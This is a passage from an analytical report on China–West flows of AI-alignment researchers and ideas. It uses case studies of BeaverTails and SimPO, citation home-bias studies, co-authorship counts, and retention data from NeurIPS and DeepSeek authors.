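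| Researchers in China and the West work together | Either or both | Co-authorship, plus a record of who contributed what |

An origin count is most useful for finding researchers who emigrated. Metz and Tan report in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (New York Times, November 2025) that seven of the 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its Superintelligence Lab were born in China. That is strong evidence that talent flows from China to the West, but it doesn't show what ideas those researchers brought with them.

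Returnees carry ideas in the other direction, from the West to China. Nikkei Asia gives two examples from AI in general: Yang Zhilin, who took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon before founding the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at Tencent. Metz and Tan mention a different Yao Shunyu, who left Anthropic for Google. Shared names like this can cause a database to list someone as a returnee by mistake.

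An idea can also travel in both directions. Suppose a researcher learns a technique at Princeton, improves it after returning to Beijing, and publishes a paper that a group in California uses. A count based on affiliations and citations would record an idea going from China to the West. That would be correct for the improvement, but the technique itself first went from the West to China.

### A test for a single idea

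For an individual method or dataset, a researcher can check the direction in three steps:

1. Define the idea narrowly and find its first public appearance, whether in a preprint, a thesis, a talk or released code.
2. Find out where its authors were working at that time and, for anyone who had emigrated, when they moved.
3. Look for later Western work that cites the idea, and separate papers that use it from papers that only mention it.

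An idea's first appearance gives only the latest date at which it could have arisen, since an author may have worked it out before moving. A draft from before the move would prove that the idea was already there, but failing to find one wouldn't prove that the idea came after the move.

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a large dataset of questions and model answers with human judgements. Annotators checked the answers against 14 categories of harm and compared them separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The separate comparisons let developers train a model to be safe without treating a refusal as a helpful answer. The authors all worked at Peking University, which places the dataset in China in mid-2023.

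BeaverTails also passes the third test. Han, Rao and colleagues, working mainly at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, used it in *WildGuard* (2024) as one of several benchmarks for a model that detects harmful requests and answers. This is better evidence than an ordinary citation because they ran their model on the Chinese team's data.

But the dataset drew partly on Western work and training. Ji and colleagues took the questions from a collection that Anthropic published in 2022 and generated the answers with Alpaca, a Stanford model. The last author, Yaodong Yang, has a doctorate from University College London. Western researchers got back a new set of labels and a way to separate two judgements about the same answer.

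**SimPO.** *SimPO* is a more precise case because its central idea fits in one formula. It changes Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) developed at Stanford. Both methods train a model on a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y*₁ and a rejected answer *y*₂. DPO minimises

−log σ( β log [π(*y*₁|*x*) / π₀(*y*₁|*x*)] − β log [π(*y*₂|*x*) / π₀(*y*₂|*x*)] )

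where π is the probability that the model gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability given by a frozen earlier copy, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with the frozen copy as the baseline. *SimPO* minimises

−log σ( (β/|*y*₁|) log π(*y*₁|*x*) − (β/|*y*₂|) log π(*y*₂|*x*) − γ )

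where |*y*| is the length of an answer. The frozen copy has gone, which saves memory. Dividing by length stops the model from gaining simply by writing longer answers, and γ sets a margin by which the preferred answer should win.

*SimPO* appeared in May 2024, when its authors were at Princeton and the University of Virginia. It was designed as a simpler alternative to DPO, which came out in May 2023, so the idea in this form is very unlikely to be older than DPO. Xia and Chen, the two authors with first degrees from China, were already at Princeton by May 2023. The parts are older (dividing a score by length was common in machine translation), but nothing about them points to China in particular.

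The test therefore shows talent moving from China to the United States, but no sign of ideas moving in that direction. There is evidence of ideas moving the other way. LLaMA-Factory, a popular training toolkit whose lead developer was at Beihang University in Beijing, added *SimPO* in the same month the paper came out.

These two examples show that the test can give a clear answer, and that the answer can differ from both counts. Finding out which result is more common would require applying the test to a random sample of alignment papers.

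### Do American researchers take up Chinese work?

Citations are the only large-scale evidence, and the most careful study of them covers chemistry. *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2022) examines whether American chemists cite Chinese work as often as similar work from elsewhere. China has long been strong in chemistry, so if good Chinese research reaches Americans easily in any field, it should do so in this one.

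They first compared all chemistry articles. Those led from China received an average of 0.94 citations from American articles, and those led from other foreign countries received 1.92. Part of that gap could reflect quality or subject matter, so they then compared a more similar group. They ranked last authors, who in chemistry usually run the laboratory, by number of papers in 31 leading journals and took the top 1%. Excluding those in the United States left 751 chemists, 156 of them in China. Together, the 751 had 78,541 articles as last author.

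Qiu and colleagues matched articles of similar observable quality and counted citations only from papers whose authors all worked at American institutions. The Chinese articles still received 28% fewer citations. Articles from other leading chemistry nations had no such discount, and those from Germany and Switzerland had a small advantage. The discount had been stable for two decades, and a similar one appeared when American patents cited scientific articles.

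The discount was half as large for chemists in China who had trained in the United States. Researchers with Chinese names who worked outside China faced no similar discount, so prejudice against Chinese people is an unlikely explanation. The authors think personal networks matter. If so, the flow of talent to the United States can help ideas from China reach Americans, who more easily notice a chemist who trained in Michigan and returned to Nanjing. Alternatively, chemists with American training may choose topics that interest Americans more.

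An earlier version of the study, *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2023), found no discount when the citing American researchers had Chinese names. Chinese-origin researchers in the United States may therefore be a channel for ideas from China, which neither an affiliation count nor an origin count would reveal. This result deserves less weight than the 28% figure because the introduction to the later revision omits it.

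Chinese ideas may reach the West more easily in alignment than in chemistry, or less easily. Alignment researchers post most of their work free online and in English, which should make Chinese papers easier to find. But the field is small, and much of its activity takes place through fellowships, workshops and forums in California and London, where few people from Chinese laboratories are present.

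### Why total citations can mislead

ETO found that Chinese institutions have a sizeable share of the most-cited AI safety articles. Many of the citations could come from China, so this share may not be evidence that the rest of the world is taking up Chinese ideas.

Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, measured this for science as a whole, using 3.75 million articles in 461 leading journals from 2000 to 2021. Papers from China accounted for 57.2% of the citations to Chinese articles. The American figure was 37.1%. A large country will naturally cite itself a lot, so they defined home bias as

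home bias = share of a country's citations that come from home − the country's share of world publications

Home bias in citations would be zero if everybody cited without regard to nationality. China's was 42.3 percentage points, the largest of any major country, compared with 15.9 for the United States. China also had the largest home bias in 18 of 20 fields.

Chinese articles received 16.9 million citations, second only to the United States with about 81 million. Without home citations, China has roughly 7 million and the United States 51 million. When Qiu and colleagues reduced each country's home citations to the number expected for its size, China fell from second to fourth, behind Britain and Germany.

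Home bias may be high because Chinese researchers cite each other too much, perhaps to please senior colleagues who review their grants, or because foreigners cite them too little. These causes have different implications for idea flow. The chemistry study suggests that too few foreign citations are at least part of the explanation.

Researchers disagree about whether China's home bias is growing. *Paper tiger?* reports that it rose steadily from 28.5 points in 2000, whereas *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (2026) reports that it is shrinking. The second paper also quotes a Japanese government study in which 62% of the citations to China's most-cited articles came from China, compared with 24% for the United States. The bias is therefore high by either account.

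Citations between the two countries are lopsided too. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026), another study of science at large, found that both countries prefer to cite their own research. American papers showed almost no tendency to cite Chinese ones, while Chinese papers showed a far stronger tendency to cite American ones.

*AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) found that Chinese AI patents are much more closely tied to American AI patents than other Chinese patents are. This is good evidence that ideas flow from the United States to China, but it doesn't rule out the reverse, because the analysis covered only Chinese patents citing American ones.

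None of these citation studies isolates alignment. *Paper tiger?* also relies on journals, while most alignment research appears at conferences or as preprints. Applying the 28% or the 42.3 points to alignment papers would be a mistake. The studies are more useful as a warning against using a Chinese paper's total citations to measure its influence in the West. An analyst should separate citations by country, and ideally read enough of the citing papers to see which ones build on the work.

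### Joint work

Papers with authors in both the US and China are easy to find, but they are hard to interpret. Stanford HAI, a research institute, counted 9,660 US–China AI papers in 2021, about five times as many as in 2010. The Emerging Technology Observatory reported growth of only 3% in 2021, but found that each country was the other's most frequent partner in AI.

Besides Carnegie's study, the New York Times article cites one by alphaXiv, a company that helps people follow AI research. AlphaXiv found that since 2018, researchers in the United States and China have worked together more often than those in any other two countries. Metz and Tan report that Microsoft worked with Chinese organisations on at least 92 important papers, and Meta on at least 28. They don't explain how alphaXiv chose the papers or say how many there were in total.

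Microsoft's number is especially hard to interpret because the company has long had laboratories in China, where some of the papers may have been written entirely. Such papers could still help ideas move between the two countries within Microsoft, but co-authorship alone doesn't show that they did.

The trend in collaboration can even reverse depending on whether joint papers are measured as a share of American or Chinese output. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) used 496,577 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and found that American papers increasingly involved Chinese partners, while China's rate of working with Americans had slipped since 2017. For example, if joint papers grow by 20%, American output by 10% and Chinese output by 50%, the joint share of American papers rises by 9% and the joint share of Chinese papers falls by 20%.

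Results also vary by subfield. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) counted pairs of co-authors in different countries and found that US–China pairs were the largest group overall, at about 12.4%. Contrary to the general pattern, international collaboration fell sharply between 2020 and 2024 in machine learning, the subfield closest to most alignment work.

Nikkei Asia reports that NeurIPS 2025 accepted 5,290 papers and that Tsinghua was the most common affiliation, followed by Google. A ranking by affiliation doesn't show how many papers had authors from both China and the US.

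At least one large co-authorship network covers alignment research specifically. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. The study compared those two communities, not countries, but adding each author's workplace to its data would show how much alignment research the United States and China do together.

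Even then, someone would have to work out which side contributed the idea. A first author in Beijing and a last author in California might mean that an American professor proposed the project, or that a Chinese student proposed it and the professor gave advice. Each author's earlier papers and statements of who did what would help.

### What happens when researchers move

AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2023), in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, tracked about 5.4 million AI papers and 363,000 scientists from 2000 to 2021. They counted a scientist as having moved if that person published AI papers from one country and later from another. China was the largest source of scientists moving to the United States, and the United States was the largest source of those moving to China.

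They then compared movers with similar scientists who hadn't moved, matching them by career length, number of papers and citations.

| | Moved from the other country | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists in China who worked with US-based co-authors | 54.45% | 2.78% |
| Scientists in the US who worked with China-based co-authors | 42.21% | 1.46% |

Movers were about 20 times as likely to collaborate with the other country in the first case and nearly 30 times in the second. The collaboration rate fell from 57% just after the move to about 36% a decade later for scientists who went to China, but rose from 45% to 51% for those who went to the United States. Emigrants from China don't seem to lose touch with researchers there, so ideas could still pass between them long after the move.

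The matching can't rule out that people with strong foreign ties are more likely to move. More important for counts by origin, the study leaves out anyone who moved before publishing. A student who goes from a Tsinghua bachelor's degree to a Princeton doctorate, with no papers in between, isn't counted as a mover. Such people are a large part of the group that a count by origin includes and a count by affiliation misses. They are also the least likely to have brought a finished research idea with them.

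AlShebli and colleagues also found that joint US-China papers attract more citations than papers from either country alone, after matching by year, team size and the last author's institution. This advantage held throughout the period for papers led from China, but became clear only in the last five years for papers led from the United States. The pattern held when they excluded each country's citations to itself. This suggests Chinese partners have become more valuable to American teams, though stronger teams may just be more likely to collaborate.

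### Hidden contribution or borrowed credit?

On one reading, affiliation counts hide China's part in Western alignment research because they give China no credit for work that Chinese researchers do at Western institutions. *SimPO* has three authors, two of whom learned mathematics and computer science at Chinese universities, and the paper might not exist without them. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie, speaking to Nikkei Asia about AI as a whole, estimated that Chinese researchers do between a quarter and a third of American research.

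On the other reading, counting by origin credits China for ideas developed in Western laboratories. Xia and Chen did their doctoral work in the United States, and an American university employed them when they improved a method that came from Stanford.

The first reading is hard to dispute as a claim about people. For ideas, the second seems the better default when researchers emigrated straight after a bachelor's degree, because few undergraduates have a research programme to take with them. That default is weaker for people who did a doctorate or ran a laboratory in China before leaving.

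Better evidence could change this. If China's part is hidden, emigrants' alignment papers should draw on work that they or their former laboratories published before the move. An analyst could measure what share of the references in these papers cite such work, and compare it with the share in papers on the same topic by colleagues at the same institution. A clearly higher share in the emigrants' papers would support the first reading. Theses, workshop papers and old code from Chinese universities that already contain the ideas in an emigrant's later papers would support it more strongly.

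The second reading would gain support if emigrants began working on alignment only after they arrived, cited the same Western papers as their colleagues, and produced ideas with no precedent in earlier Chinese work. Students refused US visas could provide a further check. If they publish similar alignment ideas from Beijing, their Chinese education and own ability probably mattered more than the American laboratory, but the laboratory probably mattered more if most of them work on something else.

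## Are Chinese-origin researchers staying in the United States?

Most Chinese-origin AI researchers who were already in the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 who were at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. But fewer Chinese graduates seem to be leaving China, and more of those who leave are going back. This evidence covers AI or science in general, and none of the studies separates out alignment researchers.

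### What each career move does to the counts

Counts by origin and by affiliation give different totals for China mainly because some people with Chinese first degrees work outside China. The table shows how one person's decision about where to work changes China's total under each count, if every author counts as one.

| Career move | China's count by origin | China's count by affiliation | Gap |
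|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese graduate starts publishing in China | +1 | +1 | No change |
| A Chinese graduate starts publishing in the US | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| A Chinese-origin researcher in the US stays there | 0 | 0 | No change |
| A Chinese-origin researcher in the US returns to China | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| A Chinese-origin researcher in the US moves to Canada | 0 | 0 | No change |
| A Chinese-origin researcher in the US stops publishing | −1 | 0 | −1 |

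Chinese-origin researchers who stay in the United States maintain the gap between the origin count and China's affiliation count, but only new emigrants widen it. Graduates who never leave China add to both counts, so they have lowered the ratio between the counts since 2019 without changing the gap. The gap can shrink even if nobody returns to China, as in the last row. For example, a researcher who leaves Princeton for a company that publishes nothing drops out of the origin count but was never in China's affiliation count.

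### The 100 researchers from NeurIPS 2019

Sheehan and Zhuang took the 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions from MacroPolo's sample of 675 authors at NeurIPS 2019 and looked up their jobs in 2025. When someone had two jobs, often at a company and a university, they used the affiliation on that person's new research.

| Position in 2025 | Researchers |
|---|---|
| US company | 41 |
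| Professor at a US university | 40 |
| Doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher in the US | 6 |
| Chinese company or university | 10 |
| Institution in another country | 3 |

Many of the 87 had moved from universities to companies since 2019. More than half of those at companies worked for Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia or Tesla. Of the ten who moved to Chinese institutions, five became professors at leading universities, two founded startups and two took leadership roles at large technology companies.

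With only 100 people, the 95% interval is about 79% to 92% for the 87%, and about 6% to 17% for the 10% who went to Chinese institutions. Both intervals should probably be a little wider, because some of the 100 wrote papers together and may have made similar career choices.

The study determined each researcher's country by where their institution is headquartered, so some of the 87 may work outside the United States, although Nikkei Asia reported that they were still in the country.

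The ten who returned are about 1.5% of the 675 authors, so if nobody else had moved, the gap would have shrunk only slightly, from 18 points in 2019 to about 16.5. Sheehan and Zhuang didn't follow the authors who were in China in 2019. If some of them have since moved to the United States, the gap would have shrunk less.

### Why newer graduates may behave differently

Everyone in the group had joined an American institution by 2019, before the pandemic travel bans and before Chinese companies had caught up in training leading models, so someone who graduated from Tsinghua in 2022 faced a different choice. The group also excludes anyone who had studied in the United States and gone home before 2019, so it overrepresents people who had already decided to stay.

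Six years may also be too short to judge whether researchers stay. In *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that 25% of US-trained science and engineering PhDs who remain active in research leave the country within 15 years of graduating. If the 100 AI researchers kept leaving American institutions at the same rate as in those six years, about 29% would be gone after 15. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one is measured from graduation and the other from 2019, but a retention rate of 87% after six years doesn't look exceptionally high.

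Chinese doctoral graduates in general have become somewhat less likely to stay in the United States. According to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, more than 90% of Chinese nationals who earned American science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later. For more recent graduates, the rate was about 83% as of 2023.

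Sheehan and Zhuang think the United States may now be losing more people before they arrive than after. They base this on changes at NeurIPS between 2019 and 2022, but they call their evidence limited. Carnegie's later study supports them. The share of Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors who worked in China rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. According to InfoCom, a Greek technology site, the study attributes the rise to both better opportunities in China and obstacles to entering the United States.

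That rise could come from fewer people leaving or from more people returning. The Business Times' *归国者* cites figures from The Economist that help distinguish the two. Among Chinese AI researchers at NeurIPS with foreign graduate degrees, the share who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025.

Suppose that everyone who did their graduate studies in China, or did none, now works there. If *g* is the share of Chinese-origin researchers who went abroad for graduate school and *r* is the share of those who returned, then

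share working in China = 1 − *g* × (1 − *r*)

In 2019, 37% of Chinese-origin authors were at Chinese institutions. With a return rate (*r*) of 12%, this implies that about 72% had left China (*g*). By 2025, 68% were working in China, according to The Economist, and a return rate of 28% implies that about 44% had left. If the return rate had stayed at 12% while *g* fell to 44%, the share working in China would have reached 61%. By this calculation, 24 points of the 31-point rise came from more people staying in China and 7 from the higher return rate. Changing the return rate first and *g* second attributes 20 points to staying and 11 to returning.

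This calculation is rough because some people with Chinese graduate degrees work abroad and the 2019 sample was small. But under either ordering, the decision not to leave accounts for about two-thirds or more of the change. If American companies have become more secretive since 2019, the true rise in returns may also be smaller than it appears, because researchers who stay in the United States and stop publishing no longer appear at NeurIPS.

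### The people behind DeepSeek

Two studies of DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, seem to suggest the opposite. Zegart and Johnston's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025) used OpenAlex, an open database of publications, to trace the careers of the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. In June 2026, the Hoover Institution published their update, which covers two more DeepSeek papers.

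| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at a US institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

In the update, 70.3% of the contributors who had moved between countries ended up in China. Thirteen authors had spent five or more years in the United States, and most of them had returned. Time spent in the United States didn't predict whether someone stayed.

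The 54% figure excludes 85 authors with no known affiliations. The share would be 65% if all of them had spent their careers in China and 41% if none had. The true share is probably closer to 65% than to 41%. In the 2025 study, the ten authors who had profiles but no institutional data had published very little, and Zegart and Johnston took them to be junior researchers.

OpenAlex builds a career history largely from publications, so "only ever at Chinese institutions" means that no foreign institution appears in someone's record. A master's student at Carnegie Mellon who published nothing there could appear never to have left China. The data can also overstate American ties, since 31 of the 49 authors with American affiliations in 2025 had them for just one year, which could reflect a single paper.

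Some of the American affiliations also appear to belong to other people. The institutions that Zegart and Johnston list for DeepSeek's authors include Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer centre in Houston, the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, and Zero to Three, an organisation in Washington. A few engineers may have worked at such places, but OpenAlex could also have merged a DeepSeek author's record with that of a doctor of the same name. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, describe such databases' author identifiers as only a preliminary solution to the problem of shared names.

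Such mergers would make too many authors look American-trained and could make people who never left China look like returnees. They could also inflate citation records, which weakens the update's claim that the 80 authors with American affiliations are the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each. The finding that DeepSeek relies mainly on people trained in China would still hold and might get stronger.

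### Why 87% and 70% can both be right

Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in the United States and tracked where they went, while Zegart and Johnston looked at the past locations of people who had worked on DeepSeek's papers. Zegart and Johnston's sample includes few of the people who stayed in America, because those people had little reason to write papers for DeepSeek.

Suppose 1,000 Chinese-origin researchers are at American institutions and 100 of them move to China. A Chinese company hires 20 of the 100, and five who stayed in the United States also contribute to its papers. Because the company's author list omits the other 975, it shows 80% of the researchers with American experience now in China, although only 10% of the original 1,000 moved there.

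The update describes retention as a problem for the United States because American institutions train researchers who leave. Some of DeepSeek's researchers did leave, and some of those returnees do important work, but a sample from one employer can't show how often researchers leave. For the same reason, the finding that 54% never left China applies to DeepSeek's staff, not to Chinese AI researchers in general.

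### Returnees in other sciences

The largest figures for returning scientists come from a working paper by Ru, Tang, Yeung and Zhou (2026), which the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions summarises. They found 31 returnees in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. Nearly 10,000 scientists returned over the period, more than half of them from the United States.

Ru and colleagues identify returnees by name and a change of affiliation, so a Chinese American from California who takes a job in Shanghai would count as a returnee. Their data cover over 1.2 million scholars who wrote more than 600,000 papers in highly selective journals from 2003 to 2022. The journals are in chemistry, physics, the life sciences and general science, so the study excludes most AI research.

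The rise from 31 to 1,409 is in the number of returnees, not the rate of return. Calculating a rate would require the number of ethnically Chinese scientists abroad each year, but the 1.2 million includes scholars of every background. The early figure is also low partly because the records begin in 2003. To be counted, a scientist returning in 2004 had to have published abroad within about a year, while one returning in 2022 could have done so at any time in nearly two decades.

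Comparing more-cited and less-cited researchers gives better evidence of a real change. Among ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States, the gap between the more-cited half and the less-cited half in how likely they were to return to China grew by about 3 percentage points from 2003 to 2022. Chemistry accounted for almost all of this growth. Returnees also seem to help their colleagues. Local scientists' citation-based quality scores rose by about 8% in the year they first wrote a paper with a returnee, and were about 15% higher three years later. A count by affiliation credits China with both the returnees' papers and their colleagues' improvement.

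### Hiring and visas in 2026

Recent reports suggest that more senior AI researchers are moving to China, but the numbers are small. InfoCom reported in April 2026 that recruiters had counted more than 30 senior researchers moving there from the United States in twelve months, up from fewer than ten the year before. One was Wu Yonghui, who left Google DeepMind for ByteDance. The Business Times also reported that Zhou Hao, who had led reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, joined Alibaba in January. Thirty departures matter to the laboratories involved, but thirty people would be a very small share of the more than 25,000 authors at NeurIPS 2025.

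Figures that are not specific to AI also show graduates and scientists moving to China. Mint's *China's best and brightest tech talent is going back to China* cites the recruitment site Zhaopin, which found that the number of recent graduates returning to China to look for work grew by 12% in 2025 and had more than doubled since 2018. Times Higher Education's *'Very difficult moment' prompts flight of US scientists to China* (2025) cites a CNN count of at least 85 scientists who had left American jobs for full-time posts at Chinese institutions since the start of 2024.

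Recruiters told Mint that some Chinese companies will match or exceed Silicon Valley salaries, but Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told Times Higher Education that Silicon Valley packages are often two or three times as large as those in China. Both could be true if Chinese companies reserve their best offers for a few senior people. CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* likewise concluded from interviews in 2026 that the pattern of migration is selective and not a simple reversal.

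The American and Chinese governments are both making it harder for researchers to move. American visa rules have long kept out some Chinese graduate students with ties to institutions linked to China's military, and the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers. China has adopted rules that let it stop citizens from leaving for months or years if they break export controls in ways that threaten national security. The Business Times cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese officials have advised leading AI experts since early 2025 not to travel to the United States. Restrictions on entering America or leaving China make the counts by institution and by origin converge, because they reduce the number of new emigrants. American restrictions that push out researchers already there have the same effect.

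Lee thinks the loss of future doctoral students may ultimately matter more than the departures. In a passage about Tsinghua, InfoCom reports that the share of engineering graduates applying to American institutions fell from 50% before 2020 to 20% in 2026, but it doesn't explain how this was measured.

The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one in China had made the opposite journey. The article is about China's attempts to recruit foreigners, so the "one" is a foreigner in China rather than a Chinese researcher who came home, and the ratio is not a return rate. It does support the earlier finding that almost all of the gap comes from Chinese-origin researchers abroad.

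### Alignment researchers

The 87% figure can't be applied to alignment researchers. If alignment was as small a share of NeurIPS 2019 as it probably was of NeurIPS 2022, only about one of the 100 researchers would have worked on it.

ChinaTalk found few full-time safety jobs in Beijing, so alignment researchers may be more likely than other AI researchers to stay in the United States. Some may return to China anyway and switch fields. If a Chinese-origin researcher leaves an alignment team in California to build commercial models at ByteDance, China's count of alignment authors falls by one when counted by origin and doesn't rise when counted by institution. The gap between the two counts shrinks by one even though China has gained no alignment researcher.

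Visa policy could also affect alignment differently from the rest of AI. Many people enter alignment through short fellowships in California and London, so a Chinese graduate who can't get a visa may miss the usual way in, even if they could have found a doctoral place or a job at home in another part of AI.

To measure whether Chinese-origin researchers stay in the United States, a study would have to record every few years where the same alignment authors work and whether they still publish on alignment. It would need both because a move back to China and a move out of the field can have the same effect on the gap between the counts by origin and by institution.
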